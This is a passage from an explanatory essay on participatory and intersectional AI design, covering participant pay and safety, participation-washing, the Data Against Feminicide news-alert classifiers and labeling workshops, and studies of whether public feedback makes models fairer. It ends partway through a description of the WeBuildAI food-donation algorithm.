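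It also helps if the designers know the setting. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) drew on Black feminist theory in a project to design an AI tool for practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. These practitioners bring together people who caused harm and people who suffered it, as an alternative to punishment. Three of the four researchers had been through such a process. The team interviewed nine practitioners, including seven people of color and four people who were nonbinary or queer. At least two must have been both, but the paper gives the figures separately, so the exact number is unclear. Reporting participants this way hides combined groups, just as a single-category test does.

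### Pay, access and safety

In the 1960s, researchers surveyed some poor American neighborhoods so often that residents began to demand a fee. One woman quoted by Arnstein pointed out that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her washing went undone. Most researchers now accept that they should pay participants, and one researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that partner organizations also need money for their staff's time. But funding for community projects is scarce, and payments may count as income and reduce participants' welfare benefits.

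Payment can also put pressure on people. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) describe how contractors for Google photographed the faces of people from minority groups on the street, offering them token rewards for signing a consent form. Google wanted more balanced data, the usual remedy for the kind of gap that *Gender Shades* had exposed. Sloane and colleagues point out that people in such schemes often cannot afford to refuse the money, and may get partial or misleading information about what they are agreeing to.

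Some projects in Kim and colleagues' sample met online or at flexible times to make it easier to take part. When someone has several needs, however, organizers have to meet them all at the same session. For example, a deaf mother who has recently immigrated may need both childcare and an interpreter who knows the sign language of her home country. If the organizers provide childcare only at the morning session and interpreting only at the evening one, she still can't attend. Asking people what they need before setting the time and budget would avoid this.

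A list of participants can endanger some of them, such as an undocumented worker or a woman hiding from a violent partner. Munarini let people register under a nickname and recorded only the closing presentations. Turnout was poor, and Munarini later suggested using calendar invitations or anonymous replies to remind people without learning who they are. Removing names gives less protection to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, because a town may have only one Black trans wheelchair user. Organizers should therefore check with such participants before publishing their words with a description of them.

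### Explaining AI

People can't make good decisions about a technology if they don't know what it could do. Arnstein gives an example from outside computing. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them didn't know what else was on offer. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

Many of the organizers interviewed by Cooper and Zafiroglu found abstract discussions of AI unproductive, and said people understood more once they saw a model at work. Participants in one project saw the point of their task once they were told why the project needed photographs of objects in different places and lighting. But a demonstration can also steer people toward accepting AI before they have considered anything else. Munarini's workshop began with ten minutes on AI's capabilities, hype and discrimination,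 and included the question of whether a company needs AI at all, which is similar to the "zero question" Vethman and colleagues recommend. The participants then proposed rules for a fictional hiring tool, such as letting candidates take the same interview in different formats.

Participants also need to see a tool's results for people like themselves. A group of Black women, for example, should see its results for Black women and be told what those results leave out. In return, they can explain things the designers don't know, such as why an applicant might have gaps in her work record.

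### Deciding what participants control

Before the design work begins, the organizers and participants should agree in writing who will make which decisions. For a hiring tool, these decisions include what counts as a good applicant, which combined groups to test it on, who may reuse the data, and what result would lead the company to abandon the tool. Without agreement on that result, participants have no way to stop a tool they think nobody should build and can only help improve it.

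Birhane and colleagues describe two projects that gave participants far more control than most projects do. In one, Masakhane, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organized themselves online to build translation systems for African languages. Nobody needed qualifications to join. Members voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles such as providing text and building models, and could object to or veto proposals. They produced 46 translation benchmarks, most of them for translating from English into one of 39 African languages.

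In the second project, Māori people in New Zealand recorded and labeled 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition and other tools. They refused to share the recordings with companies. They insisted that Māori people build any technology that used the data and benefit directly from it. They could enforce these conditions because they held the data.

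Even when a community has control, some of its members may have less say than others, and Birhane and colleagues warn that the idea of a community can hide differences in power. A majority of a language's speakers might vote to release recordings in which women talk about their health. An intersectional project could give the people most affected by a decision a separate vote on it, or a veto. That would slow the project down, and someone would have to decide who qualifies, but a simple majority vote would let the least affected members decide.

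### Handling disagreement

People who share a disadvantage still disagree. Delgado and colleagues contrast two traditions for handling these disagreements. In social choice theory, people rank a set of options, often written by experts, and a formula combines the rankings. In deliberation, small groups discuss the evidence and can change their minds. Combining rankings is quick, but a small group of people who share several disadvantages will lose most votes. In deliberation, they can explain their reasons, although people with more status may dominate the discussion.

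Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about where to put six playgrounds in a neighborhood that was half Black and half white. The city proposed four for the white district and two for the Black one. When several Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs, which most residents did not appear to understand. They gave in. Federal observers could see that a fairer division was affordable, and an adviser working for the residents might have told them so.

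AI projects are at least as technical, so participants may need an expert of their own. Organizers should also check who is on each side of a disagreement. Suppose most migrants like a job-matching app that shares their location with employers, but several migrant women object because they have left violent partners. A majority vote would hide the danger to these women. They might find it easier to raise their objection in a meeting without men from their community. If the project goes ahead anyway, the record should include their objection and the reason for overruling it.

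Participants sometimes reject the task itself. Some organizers told Cooper and Zafiroglu that participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to a discussion of data labels. Cooper and Zafiroglu want designers to treat frustration and refusal as information about the system, and to find ways to turn personal stories into feedback engineers can use.

### Reporting back

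After the interviews, the researchers on the restorative justice project took their findings back to six of the nine practitioners to check that they were accurate. The practitioners then imagined how technology might help them mediate a conflict, and decided which features mattered most. The researchers turned the practitioners' values into criteria for comparing language models, such as whether an answer considers unequal power between the people involved, for instance because of race or gender. The paper is evidence that the researchers listened carefully, but Wang and colleagues published it before finishing the evaluation, so it doesn't yet show that the work has produced a useful tool.

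A report to participants should list what they asked for, what the designers changed, and what they refused to change and why. It should also give results for the combined groups who took part, since results may have improved on average but not for them. Reporting should also continue after the launch. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that nonprofits were no longer using the tools the researchers had built for them. Researchers had moved to other universities, or a nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the tool obsolete. Some partners still gained funding or better records, but a project that promises people a working system has to budget for maintenance.

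### Participation-washing and unpaid work

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization involves people to make a decision look fair but gives them little influence over it. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last of which means a genuine, long-term partnership. Arnstein had earlier made a similar complaint, citing a French student poster from 1968 that conjugates "participate" through I, you, he and we, and ends with "they profit".

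Even a modest consultation sometimes changes a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their checks, so the city dropped the lessons and planned new sources of credit instead. A researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended even two-hour sessions as "better than nothing". That is true if the session changes something, but if the company ignores it and then advertises its "community input", the participants would have been better off not taking part. Publishing the list of requests and refusals would let outsiders see whether the session changed anything, although the company would still have chosen what to ask.

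The complaint about unpaid work also applies outside workshops. Sloane and colleagues count people who label images, solve bot-detection puzzles on websites or rate their drivers as participants in building AI, mostly without acknowledgment or pay. They recommend asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying those who agree. Companies could do this fairly easily for labelers and workshop participants, but paying a billion users for each click would be impractical, so an opt-out is a more realistic demand for those users.

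Intersectional projects can add to the burden on participants. If twenty teams in a city each want to interview five disabled migrant women, and only thirty such women are in touch with any organization, each woman will receive more than three requests on average. Paying them makes this fairer but doesn't make it less tiring. Teams can read earlier interviews and complaints before asking for new interviews, and share what they learn if the participants agree. They should also accept that an organization may be too busy to help.

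### One person as the voice of a group

A company that invites one disabled Black woman to a panel may treat her as speaking for women, Black people and disabled people at once. She can speak about her own life, but nobody in those groups chose her to represent them. Arnstein criticized officials for filling a few board seats with "worthy" poor people who answered to no constituency and whom the other members could outvote.

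One person's account can still be valuable, as when Costanza-Chock's story of the airport scanner exposed a flaw in its design. Designers can treat such testimony as a reason to investigate, then look for more people with similar experiences and count cases where possible. For decisions that bind others, they can ask organizations to elect representatives and let the organizations replace any who do a poor job. This partly answers the objection, but the smallest combined groups may have no organization to hold an election.

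Some researchers use models in place of participants. One team couldn't ask people to vote on every allocation of resources, so it trained models of selected participants to decide for them. Other researchers have used language models to generate interview answers. These methods save people's time, but a simulated disabled migrant can't object to the project, and a model trained on little data about disabled migrants will probably fill the gaps with what is typical of other people.

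### Companies that ignore the result, or take it

Participants can rarely make a company act on what they say. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why companies are unlikely to grant them that power voluntarily. Managers answer to shareholders, companies often avoid liability for what happens when people use their products, and partnering with an advocacy group can expose a company to public criticism. Some of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees raised similar concerns. One said targets came from the top of the organization, and an academic researcher had grown "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course.

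Birhane and colleagues are more worried about companies using the result for their own benefit. Masakhane's members share their data and benchmarks, so a large company with more computing power could use them to build a commercial product. The company might then profit and become the recognized authority on African languages, while the people who speak them gain little.

The Māori project suggests that participants can respond by keeping their data and setting conditions for its use. A contract could also require a company to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation, or to stop if a test fails. Both approaches work only if the company needs something from the participants. It may need recordings of a rare language, but it seldom needs anything from an applicant its software has rejected. She is more likely to get power from a law, a court or a union. Birhane and colleagues also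 caution that participation organized by private companies can't replace democratic government. For example, a panel of volunteers has no authority to decide whether police may use face recognition on everyone else.

### General-purpose models

Participatory design works best with a particular system and a known group of people, but a company that makes a general-purpose model wants to sell it for almost any use, anywhere. Sloane and colleagues also point out that software companies profit by adding customers at little extra cost, whereas serious consultation costs money in every new setting.

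Suresh and colleagues reviewed how developers of such models gather outside opinions, and concluded that these methods face a "participatory ceiling". In the most common method, paid workers choose the better of two answers and the developer trains the model on their choices, but the workers don't decide what "better" means. In another, the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model and propose their own. This gave the public more influence, but the developers kept the principles with broad support and dropped the more divisive ones.

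The sample for that exercise was representative by age, gender, income and geography, a list that does not include race or disability. Even in a perfectly representative sample of 1,000, a group defined by a combination of traits that makes up 1 percent of the population would have only about ten members. A principle that nearly everyone else liked would pass even if all ten opposed it, and a protection that mattered only to them would fail for lack of support.

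Suresh and colleagues also argue that the questions participants are asked are too abstract. A teacher may have no strong view on whether respect matters more than clarity in an AI model, but could say a great deal about an AI tutor in her own classroom. They therefore propose moving most participation from the general model to two layers built on top of it.

| Layer | What it contains | Who could take part | Example from medicine |
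|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general model | Mainly its developer, with outside advice | A model that can process speech and text |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field | Patient groups, unions, nonprofits, local governments | Recordings of different accents, and tests for known racial biases |
| Surface | One use in one place | The people who work there and those it serves | A clinic's decision on whether software may transcribe appointments |

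In their medical example, a patient organization in a mostly Black community collects recordings of African American speech and asks Black midwives which errors would be most dangerous in maternity care. An Asian American organization does the same for its members' accents and for mental health care. The organizations pool their data to adapt a shared model, and each clinic can then decide whether to use it without repeating all the work. The middle layer could especially help people disadvantaged in several ways, because a single clinic might see too few Black mothers with a particular condition to test the software, while a network of clinics would see enough.

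The middle layer could also give people some bargaining power over the developer. Suresh and colleagues imagine journalists' organizations jointly demanding payment for the use of their work in training data, which few writers could get alone.

These examples are hypothetical, so they show how the arrangement might work but provide no evidence that it does. Somebody would have to pay for the middle layer, and the larger patient organizations might dominate it. A model adapted for medicine also inherits faults from the general model underneath, which the developer could change or withdraw at any time. Elmqvist and colleagues nevertheless reach a similar conclusion about where participation is feasible, because they think no community process can overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models. They cite Masakhane, which grew to hundreds of people, as evidence that participation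 can expand, but its members were building their own translation systems, not trying to influence a company's model.

A larger gap in the proposal is that many people use general-purpose chatbots directly, with no clinic, school or union in between. If a migrant woman asks one whether her employer may dismiss her for being pregnant, there is no surface layer where people like her decided how it should answer. Suresh and colleagues expect developers to respond to demands from the layers above, but for users like her, the company still decides how the chatbot answers, unless a law limits its choices.

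## What happened when activists who record killings of women helped design their own AI tools?

Since about 2020, activists in the Americas have worked with university researchers on software that searches the news for reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. The project, Data Against Feminicide, applied the principles of data feminism from the start of the design process, and its researchers recorded how useful different groups found the software. Its leaders include Catherine D'Ignazio, who co-wrote *Data Feminism* and directs the Data + Feminism Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Helena Suárez Val, who has recorded feminicides in Uruguay for more than ten years.

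### Why official counts fall short

The United Nations estimates that about 87,000 women worldwide were intentionally killed in 2017, nearly 60 percent of them by partners or relatives (cited by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues in *News as Data for Activists*). Nobody knows exactly how many feminicides there are, partly because governments count them badly. Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio (2023) report in *Data activism against feminicide* that some laws leave out killings of trans women or killings in public places. Authorities also make data hard to obtain, fail to investigate deaths properly and misclassify them, particularly when the victim was trans, Indigenous or from a racial minority. D'Ignazio and colleagues (2022), who interviewed ten organizations in six countries, describe official figures as often absent, incomplete and contested.

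Activists therefore compile their own lists, mostly from news reports. Ida B. Wells used the same method in 1895 to document lynchings in the United States. Cruxên and colleagues identified more than 180 initiatives worldwide that collect data on gender-related violence. A typical activist searches the web or receives Google Alerts, reads each report, and copies the details one by one into a spreadsheet. Much of this work is unpaid, and it involves hours of reading about violent deaths. The reports often blame the victim or omit basic facts about her, and newspapers give less coverage to killings in poor communities.

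### The two tools

Researchers began the project by interviewing ten activist groups, for 77 to 115 minutes each, and learned that many found most of their cases in online news. They had not set out to build AI, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The revolution shall not be automated*. In August 2020, *Feminicide & machine learning* proposed automating part of the search. The activists rejected full automation and kept the final decision on each case, D'Ignazio told MIT News.

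The simpler of the two tools is a browser extension that highlights names, places, dates, ages and any words the user chooses, so that an activist can find the details in an article quickly. The other tool sends email alerts, and works in five steps:

1. Once a day, the system runs each group's search terms on Media Cloud, an academic service that follows more than 60,000 online news sources, on Google Alerts, and on a paid service called NewsCatcher.
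2. It downloads the matching articles and extracts the text and publication date.
3. A classifier estimates how likely each article is to be relevant, and the system discards those that score below a threshold, normally 0.75.
4. The system looks for people, dates and ages in the remaining articles, and groups the articles that seem to describe the same killing.
5. The group receives an email with links, and can look through earlier results on a website.

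Several of these steps reflect what activists had told the researchers. Activists found it exhausting to read one report after another about the same death, so the system groups those reports. The team extracted people, dates and ages because activists look for these when they review an article, and it added local news sites that activists had been checking by hand.

Activists also influenced what counts as a case. Some groups record every gender-related killing in a country, while others record only killings of Indigenous women, or of Black women by police, so the same article can be relevant to one group and irrelevant to another. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) describe collecting and labeling articles in several rounds, looking for the model's weaknesses after each one, and using the labeling to question whom the word "feminicide"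 includes and excludes. They then measured the models' performance, read the results, and evaluated the models with the activists.

### The first pilot

The default English and Spanish classifiers were each trained on about 400 labeled articles. The lab and a partner organization labeled articles found with the partner's search terms, and other groups sent more examples. The classifiers used logistic regression, a simple method that assigns positive or negative weights to features of a text, such as its words, and converts the total into a probability.

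Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that the model classified 81 percent of 74 test articles correctly and found 93 percent of those about feminicide. It therefore made about 14 mistakes. At most five of these could have been missed articles about feminicide, so at least nine were false alarms. False alarms are the less serious error here, because an activist can delete an irrelevant article but will never see one that the classifier discarded.

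Seven groups used the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Three in Latin America and one in the United States recorded all feminicides in their area. The other three, all in the United States, recorded killings of Black or Indigenous women. Every week, the groups rated their agreement that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

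| What the group recorded | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Deaths of Black women involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides (the four other groups) | 3.86 |

The four groups with the broad definition found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. The other three sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that they lost time using the alerts. The ratings covered both tools, and Dogan notes that the highlighter helped everyone, so the alerts alone might have scored lower.

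A classifier can fail a group with a narrow focus even if it detects every woman's death equally well. Suppose 15,000 articles match a search, 100 of them describe a feminicide, and 10 of those 100 victims are Black. If the classifier finds 93 percent of the feminicides and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other articles, it will send 242 alerts. A group that records all feminicides can use 93 of them, or 38 percent, while a group that records only killings of Black women can use about 9, or less than 4 percent. An accuracy score for the whole test set does not measure this difference.

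The classifier may also have been worse at detecting killings of Black and Indigenous women. Dogan suggests that too few of the training articles were about these women, and that journalists write about them differently. More training data could help with both problems, but not when no newspaper reports a death. Activists say this happens often, so some of them rely on social media instead.

The comparison is small, since each of the three low averages comes from a single group, and only one of the four satisfied groups worked in the United States. But the activists' accounts of empty or useless alerts explain the low ratings well. Dogan concludes that participatory methods "cannot fully mitigate" failures for people disadvantaged in several ways. The team had interviewed activists at length and shared their politics, yet the first version still worked worst for groups recording the deaths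 of Black and Indigenous women. The pilot did expose the problem within weeks, while the researchers could still rebuild the system and were willing to.

### Separate models for separate groups

The researchers then developed new English models with two of the organizations that the general model had served poorly. Suresh (2023) names these collaborators in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* as the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which researches violence against Indigenous people, and the African American Policy Forum, which Kimberlé Crenshaw co-founded.

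To train such a model, the team took relevant articles from an organization's own database and then looked for irrelevant ones that the model could easily mistake for them. For a group that records police killings of Black women, a useful negative example might be a report of police killing a Black man. The wording would be nearly the same, so the model would have to learn from the few words that differ, whereas it would learn almost nothing from an article about football.

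Some of the new models combined two classifiers. For police killings of women, the team trained one classifier on all the articles to recognize police violence, and the other only on articles about police violence to separate feminicides from other cases. Splitting the task makes it easier because the model can learn to recognize police violence from many articles, and needs the scarce articles about women only to learn the remaining distinction.

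Bhargava and colleagues report that in early evaluations the new models returned "a much higher fraction of relevant results" than the general one, but they give no figure. Such a gain would address the complaint about useless alerts. But a model can raise that fraction by sending fewer alerts, so evaluations also need to count the cases it misses. An activist who records a rarely reported kind of killing may prefer deleting twenty irrelevant articles to missing one death.

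The project's researchers built a model around the smaller group's own purpose, which required collecting new data and maintaining another model for each group. Most fairness research responds to combined groups differently. The methods for fairer training described earlier, for example, adjust one model until its results are similar for everyone.

Better models still depend on what journalists write. Articles often omit a victim's race or Indigenous identity, and many misgender trans women, so the text may not contain the information a classifier needs. The researchers also found that many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish on Facebook, by text message or as PDFs, or don't publish online at all. The system can't collect this coverage, which most affects the groups that need it most.

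### From seven groups to 26

By the time Bhargava and colleagues described the system, 26 groups had set up projects on it. It was running almost 100 searches and processing about 100,000 articles a day. Two of the projects illustrate how much reading it can save:

| | Women Count USA | Mumalá (Argentina) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching articles per day | About 15,000 | About 800 |
| Share the classifier accepted | 0.94% | 9% |
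| Articles left per day, before grouping | About 140 | About 70 |

Users with broad definitions were enthusiastic. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, a group in Argentina, called the tool "marvelous" and said it saved time and spared its members some of the emotional burden. In Brazil, Silvana Mariano, who directs a feminicide research laboratory, told Cruxên and colleagues that the tools and the exchange of experiences had helped her team use their time better and widen their monitoring.

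These statements are good evidence that some activists valued the system, but weaker evidence of how much it improved their work, because there was no comparison group. Wilcox might have found many of the 38 cases with her old methods, given the same hours. Nobody compared the system with one built without activists, so it is hard to separate the effect of their participation from the effect of having 60,000 news sources and a classifier. Their participation clearly led to particular features, such as the local sources and the separate models. The evaluations cover how activists find and record cases, not whether more complete lists lead to better laws or fewer killings.

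The system has also been fragile. Media Cloud had severe problems in late 2021 and early 2022, and for more than three months the alerts delivered nothing. Many activists stopped using them. Bhargava and colleagues regard this as an ethical problem as well as a technical one, because activists had come to rely on the researchers. In *Catherine D'Ignazio, Counting Feminicide*, a review of D'Ignazio's book about the project, Yuce (2026) asks how such tools can outlast academic funding and finds no settled answer.

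The project has nevertheless kept growing. According to Ars Electronica, an arts organization that gave the project an honorary mention, it has worked with five Brazilian human rights organizations since 2023 on labeling data and testing models, and has begun a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. Northeastern University's *Counterdata Network* describes a later version of the tool, including experiments with summarizing articles automatically and extracting dates and the people involved. Summaries could spare activists some distressing reading, but they might repeat an article's blaming of the victim or omit a detail that would identify the death as a feminicide.

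### Labeling the news together

The researchers have since turned from finding news reports to examining how journalists write them. They wondered whether software could, for instance, point out victim-blaming in a draft article or help activists hold newspapers to account. Such software would need a collection of articles labelled for good and bad practices. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes how 79 people from 35 countries, mostly activists, journalists and researchers, helped create one between December 2024 and October 2025.

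AI companies usually write the labeling instructions themselves and pay distant workers to follow them. The researchers instead drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices and invited participants to change it. Good practices included using the active voice to show that the killer was responsible ("he killed his wife") and giving a helpline number. Bad ones included sensational language, misgendering, and quoting neighbors who called the killer a good father.

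The first workshop, with 50 people working in English, Spanish and Portuguese, showed how hard it would be to agree on one list. "Passionate outburst", an English example of sensational language, was translated for Spanish speakers as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. Guidelines from different countries also conflict. Some newspapers name victims to honor them, but in some Aboriginal communities in Australia, naming the dead seriously violates custom.

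But a classifier needs fairly consistent labels. Gao and colleagues tried to settle such differences through what they call a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that participants negotiate for one purpose in one setting. They didn't want to use a majority vote or decide on their own. To make agreement possible, they narrowed the setting by holding separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and in English, with 14, and dividing each into small groups by country or region.

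The Spanish workshop produced some of the project's best examples of intersectional analysis. One group discussed a Cuban article about a 17-year-old mother from a poor settlement, which reported that her killer had struck her with a machete. One participant had labeled this detail as sensational, and another pointed out that it also portrayed the whole community as violent. The first participant agreed, recalling that the press in Chile had covered killings in upper-class circles with far more dignity, and concluded that the label for presenting people as alien should also include such details. A Mexican group examined an article that repeatedly mentioned the victim's sex work but changed its description of her killer from "client" to "banker". The group proposed labels for what journalists write about perpetrators. A list of labels that considered only gender could have missed how both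 articles used class.

Participants in the English workshop found it harder to agree. They came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They had much to tell one another, for example about "honor killings" and "dowry deaths", but shared too little context to make a common list. Gao and colleagues concluded that geography mattered more than language for this task. Under their approach, each additional setting needs its own workshop, facilitators and perhaps its own labels, and they were still considering whether they had the capacity for a second Portuguese workshop.

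### Pay and emotional burden

The organizers didn't pay people for the introductory workshop. For the later ones they paid $60, or $100 to participants who also led a small group. Afterwards, 28 people went on labeling articles at home for a base payment of $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labeled more. They averaged 15.5 articles each. Someone who labeled one article earned $40, while someone who labeled 60 would have earned at most $190, or about $3 per article. The researchers chose this arrangement because paying per article would have rewarded speed, and some people spend longer on an article or find it more painful to read.

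Participants had no say in how much they were paid. The researchers considered asking them, but decided that consulting them would be a burden when budgets and university rules largely fixed the amounts. They told participants at the start of the home labeling that they would be paid, but not how much. Some payments arrived late, and the researchers sometimes had to advance the money themselves. Feedback on pay was mostly positive, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that dissatisfied people may have kept quiet.

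To help with the emotional strain, the organizers encouraged breaks, ran a group chat and held a weekly video call where people could discuss an article or just talk. They also let participants decide how much to do. More participation is not always better when the work is reading about murdered women. Many people who attended the workshops chose not to label articles afterwards.

### Whether to use AI at all

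Gao and colleagues left open whether the labeled articles should ever be used to build an AI tool. Participants suggested many uses, but also worried that AI would make news stories more alike, take the humanity out of them or introduce false information. One hoped that making the dataset would teach people enough about media coverage that the AI system might be unnecessary. The researchers came to see the plan to build AI partly as a reason to bring people together to think about the news.

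That is unusual, because none of the 80 projects Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out AI. This openness will be tested if participants decide against a tool the researchers want to build. Everyone who answered the feedback survey said learning about feminist AI was a main reason they joined, so activists who want nothing to do with AI were probably underrepresented.

### Could a bank or a welfare office do the same?

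Some of the project's methods would be easy to copy. A welfare office that uses software to select claims for investigation could ask advice centers for examples of wrongful accusations, as the researchers asked activists for articles. It could look for honest claims that resemble fraud and test the software on them. It could also report separately how well the software works for disabled migrants or single mothers, and build a different tool for them if the general model fails.

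In Data Against Feminicide, the people who helped with the design also used the system. They chose to sign up, set their own search terms and decided what went into their databases. A bad alert wasted their time, and they could stop reading the emails. In a welfare office, by contrast, the users are officials, and a claimant, who can't opt out, can lose her income because of a bad alert.

The activists and researchers also wanted the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier, and that other settings may involve deeper conflicts over values and power. For example, a bank wants to avoid bad loans while an applicant wants credit on fair terms, and a workshop can't remove that conflict. A bank that adopted this approach would also have to accept slower work for uncertain gains. Gao and colleagues spent months on labeling that a company could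 have outsourced and finished in a week.

A defender of the approach could reply that banks and welfare offices also want to avoid mistakes, and that rejected applicants know about mistakes the staff never see. This is a good reason to involve applicants in finding errors. But they would have much less influence over what the institution counts as an error than the activists in Data Against Feminicide, who could decide this for themselves.

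## Does participation lead to better systems or better lives?

Nobody compared the feminicide tools with similar ones designed without activists, and most research on participatory AI lacks such a comparison. Researchers also mean different things when they say that participation makes AI "better": a more accurate or fairer model, better decisions by the people who use it, a good experience for participants, or better lives for the people those decisions affect.

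*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fair model may not lead to fair results for people. A lender could approve creditworthy Black women and creditworthy white men at the same rate, which satisfies a common measure of fairness. But if the Black women it wrongly rejects have fewer other lenders to turn to, each mistake harms them more.

### Does public feedback make a model fairer?

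*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) asked members of the public to correct a model that accepts or rejects loan applications. In the first study, 58 people had 20 minutes to look through the model's decisions, mark them as fair or unfair, and change how much weight the model gave to facts such as income. In the second, 66 people could also see how each correction changed the model's accuracy and fairness.

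The researchers tried several ways of using this feedback. In both studies, one method was to reverse the decisions people had marked as unfair, add them to the training data and retrain the model. The table gives the results, with fairness measured by the impact ratio between the groups with the lowest and highest approval rates. The two studies used different training data, so their starting points differ.

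| | Study 1, before | Study 1, after | Study 2, before | Study 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Impact ratio by gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Impact ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Impact ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the first study, all three ratios rose slightly but stayed below four-fifths. In the second, only the marital status ratio improved. When the researchers also applied the weights people had chosen in the second study, the gender ratio fell to 0.78 and the age ratio to 0.53.

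The participants may not have been trying to equalize approval rates. In the first study, 39 people changed the weight of car ownership and only 28 changed the weight of gender, so many may have been correcting decisions that seemed unreasonable for other reasons. In the second, 31 of 66 said that people should get the same treatment whether or not the law protects them. A model can therefore score worse on a standard fairness measure and still be closer to what the participants wanted.

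The participants were paid volunteers from a recruitment website, and the researchers did not seek out people whom a lender had refused. Taka and colleagues also measured fairness separately by gender, marital status and age, so older single women could have fared better or worse after the feedback without this showing in the figures.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) report more success with a method they call participatory. For each stakeholder, the method scores every combination of decision and outcome, then looks for a compromise. In two case studies, it did better on several measures than models that only predicted outcomes. But it also accepts synthesized scores, so it can run without consulting real stakeholders. Its success is evidence that weighing several interests can improve a system, but an engineer could do that alone.

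### Does it matter who builds or judges a system?

One argument for participation is that people with different lives notice different mistakes. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested a version of this idea on programmers. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's math scores from biographical facts of the kind found on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

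- one got training data in which some kinds of people were underrepresented, as often happens in practice
- one got data without this problem
- one got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- one got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting such data

The researchers then compared the predictions with the true scores. They also checked whether a prediction changed when they altered only a candidate's gender.

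Flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with better data produced less biased programs, and about a third of this benefit came from their extra effort. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random error, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. However, men's errors tended to resemble each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's canceled out more error than averaging two men's. A mixed team may therefore do better even if its members are individually no less biased.

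The researchers could randomize the data but not the engineers' gender or race. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to draw conclusions about Black women. The engineers all had the same task and could not change it, while participants in a design project can sometimes ask why the task exists or point out who is missing from the data. If flawed data are the main problem, affected people may help most by raising these issues, but this experiment didn't test that.

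People also shape AI systems by judging examples, such as whether a message is offensive or a chatbot's answer is safe. Suppose 100 people rate a message that threatens Muslim women, and 5 of the raters are Muslim women. All 5 call it dangerous, but only 10 of the other 95 do, so a majority vote would label the message safe. Looking at women's ratings separately would not help much. If 50 of the raters were women, and the 45 who were not Muslim called the message dangerous at the same rate as the men, only about 20 percent of the women would call it dangerous.

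This example is invented, and combined groups don't always judge differently. In their first study, Taka and colleagues found no effect of participants' age, gender, ethnicity or any combination of these on how their feedback changed the fairness of the loan model. But a sample of 58 people contains very few from any one combined group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Personal experience may also matter less in judging a loan than in recognizing a threat.

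*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes how Tattle, a civic technology organization in India, brought together 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others to write 2,000 Hindi prompts that test chatbots for safety. Tattle chose them because of their experience. Many belonged to marginalized communities or worked closely with them, and knew how abuse can combine gender with caste or religion. The group met for six 90-minute workshops. Tattle had chosen hate as the first topic, and the group chose sex-related crimes as the second.

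Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied disagreements over fair pay and who should control the data, but did not measure whether any chatbot became safer. As a fairly simple first comparison, researchers could give the same chatbots Tattle's prompts and an equal number translated from English, then count the failures that only one set exposed.

### Do people make better decisions?

The best evidence on decisions comes from 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Grocery stores and other donors call it when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organization, and a volunteer drives the food there. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organization was convenient or came to mind, so 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations.

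Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing an algorithm for this task with 23 participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organizations. It works in four steps:

1. Each participant compares pairs of organizations that differ in distance, neighborhood poverty, size and other factors, and says which should get a donation. Software estimates from the answers how much weight that person gives to each factor.
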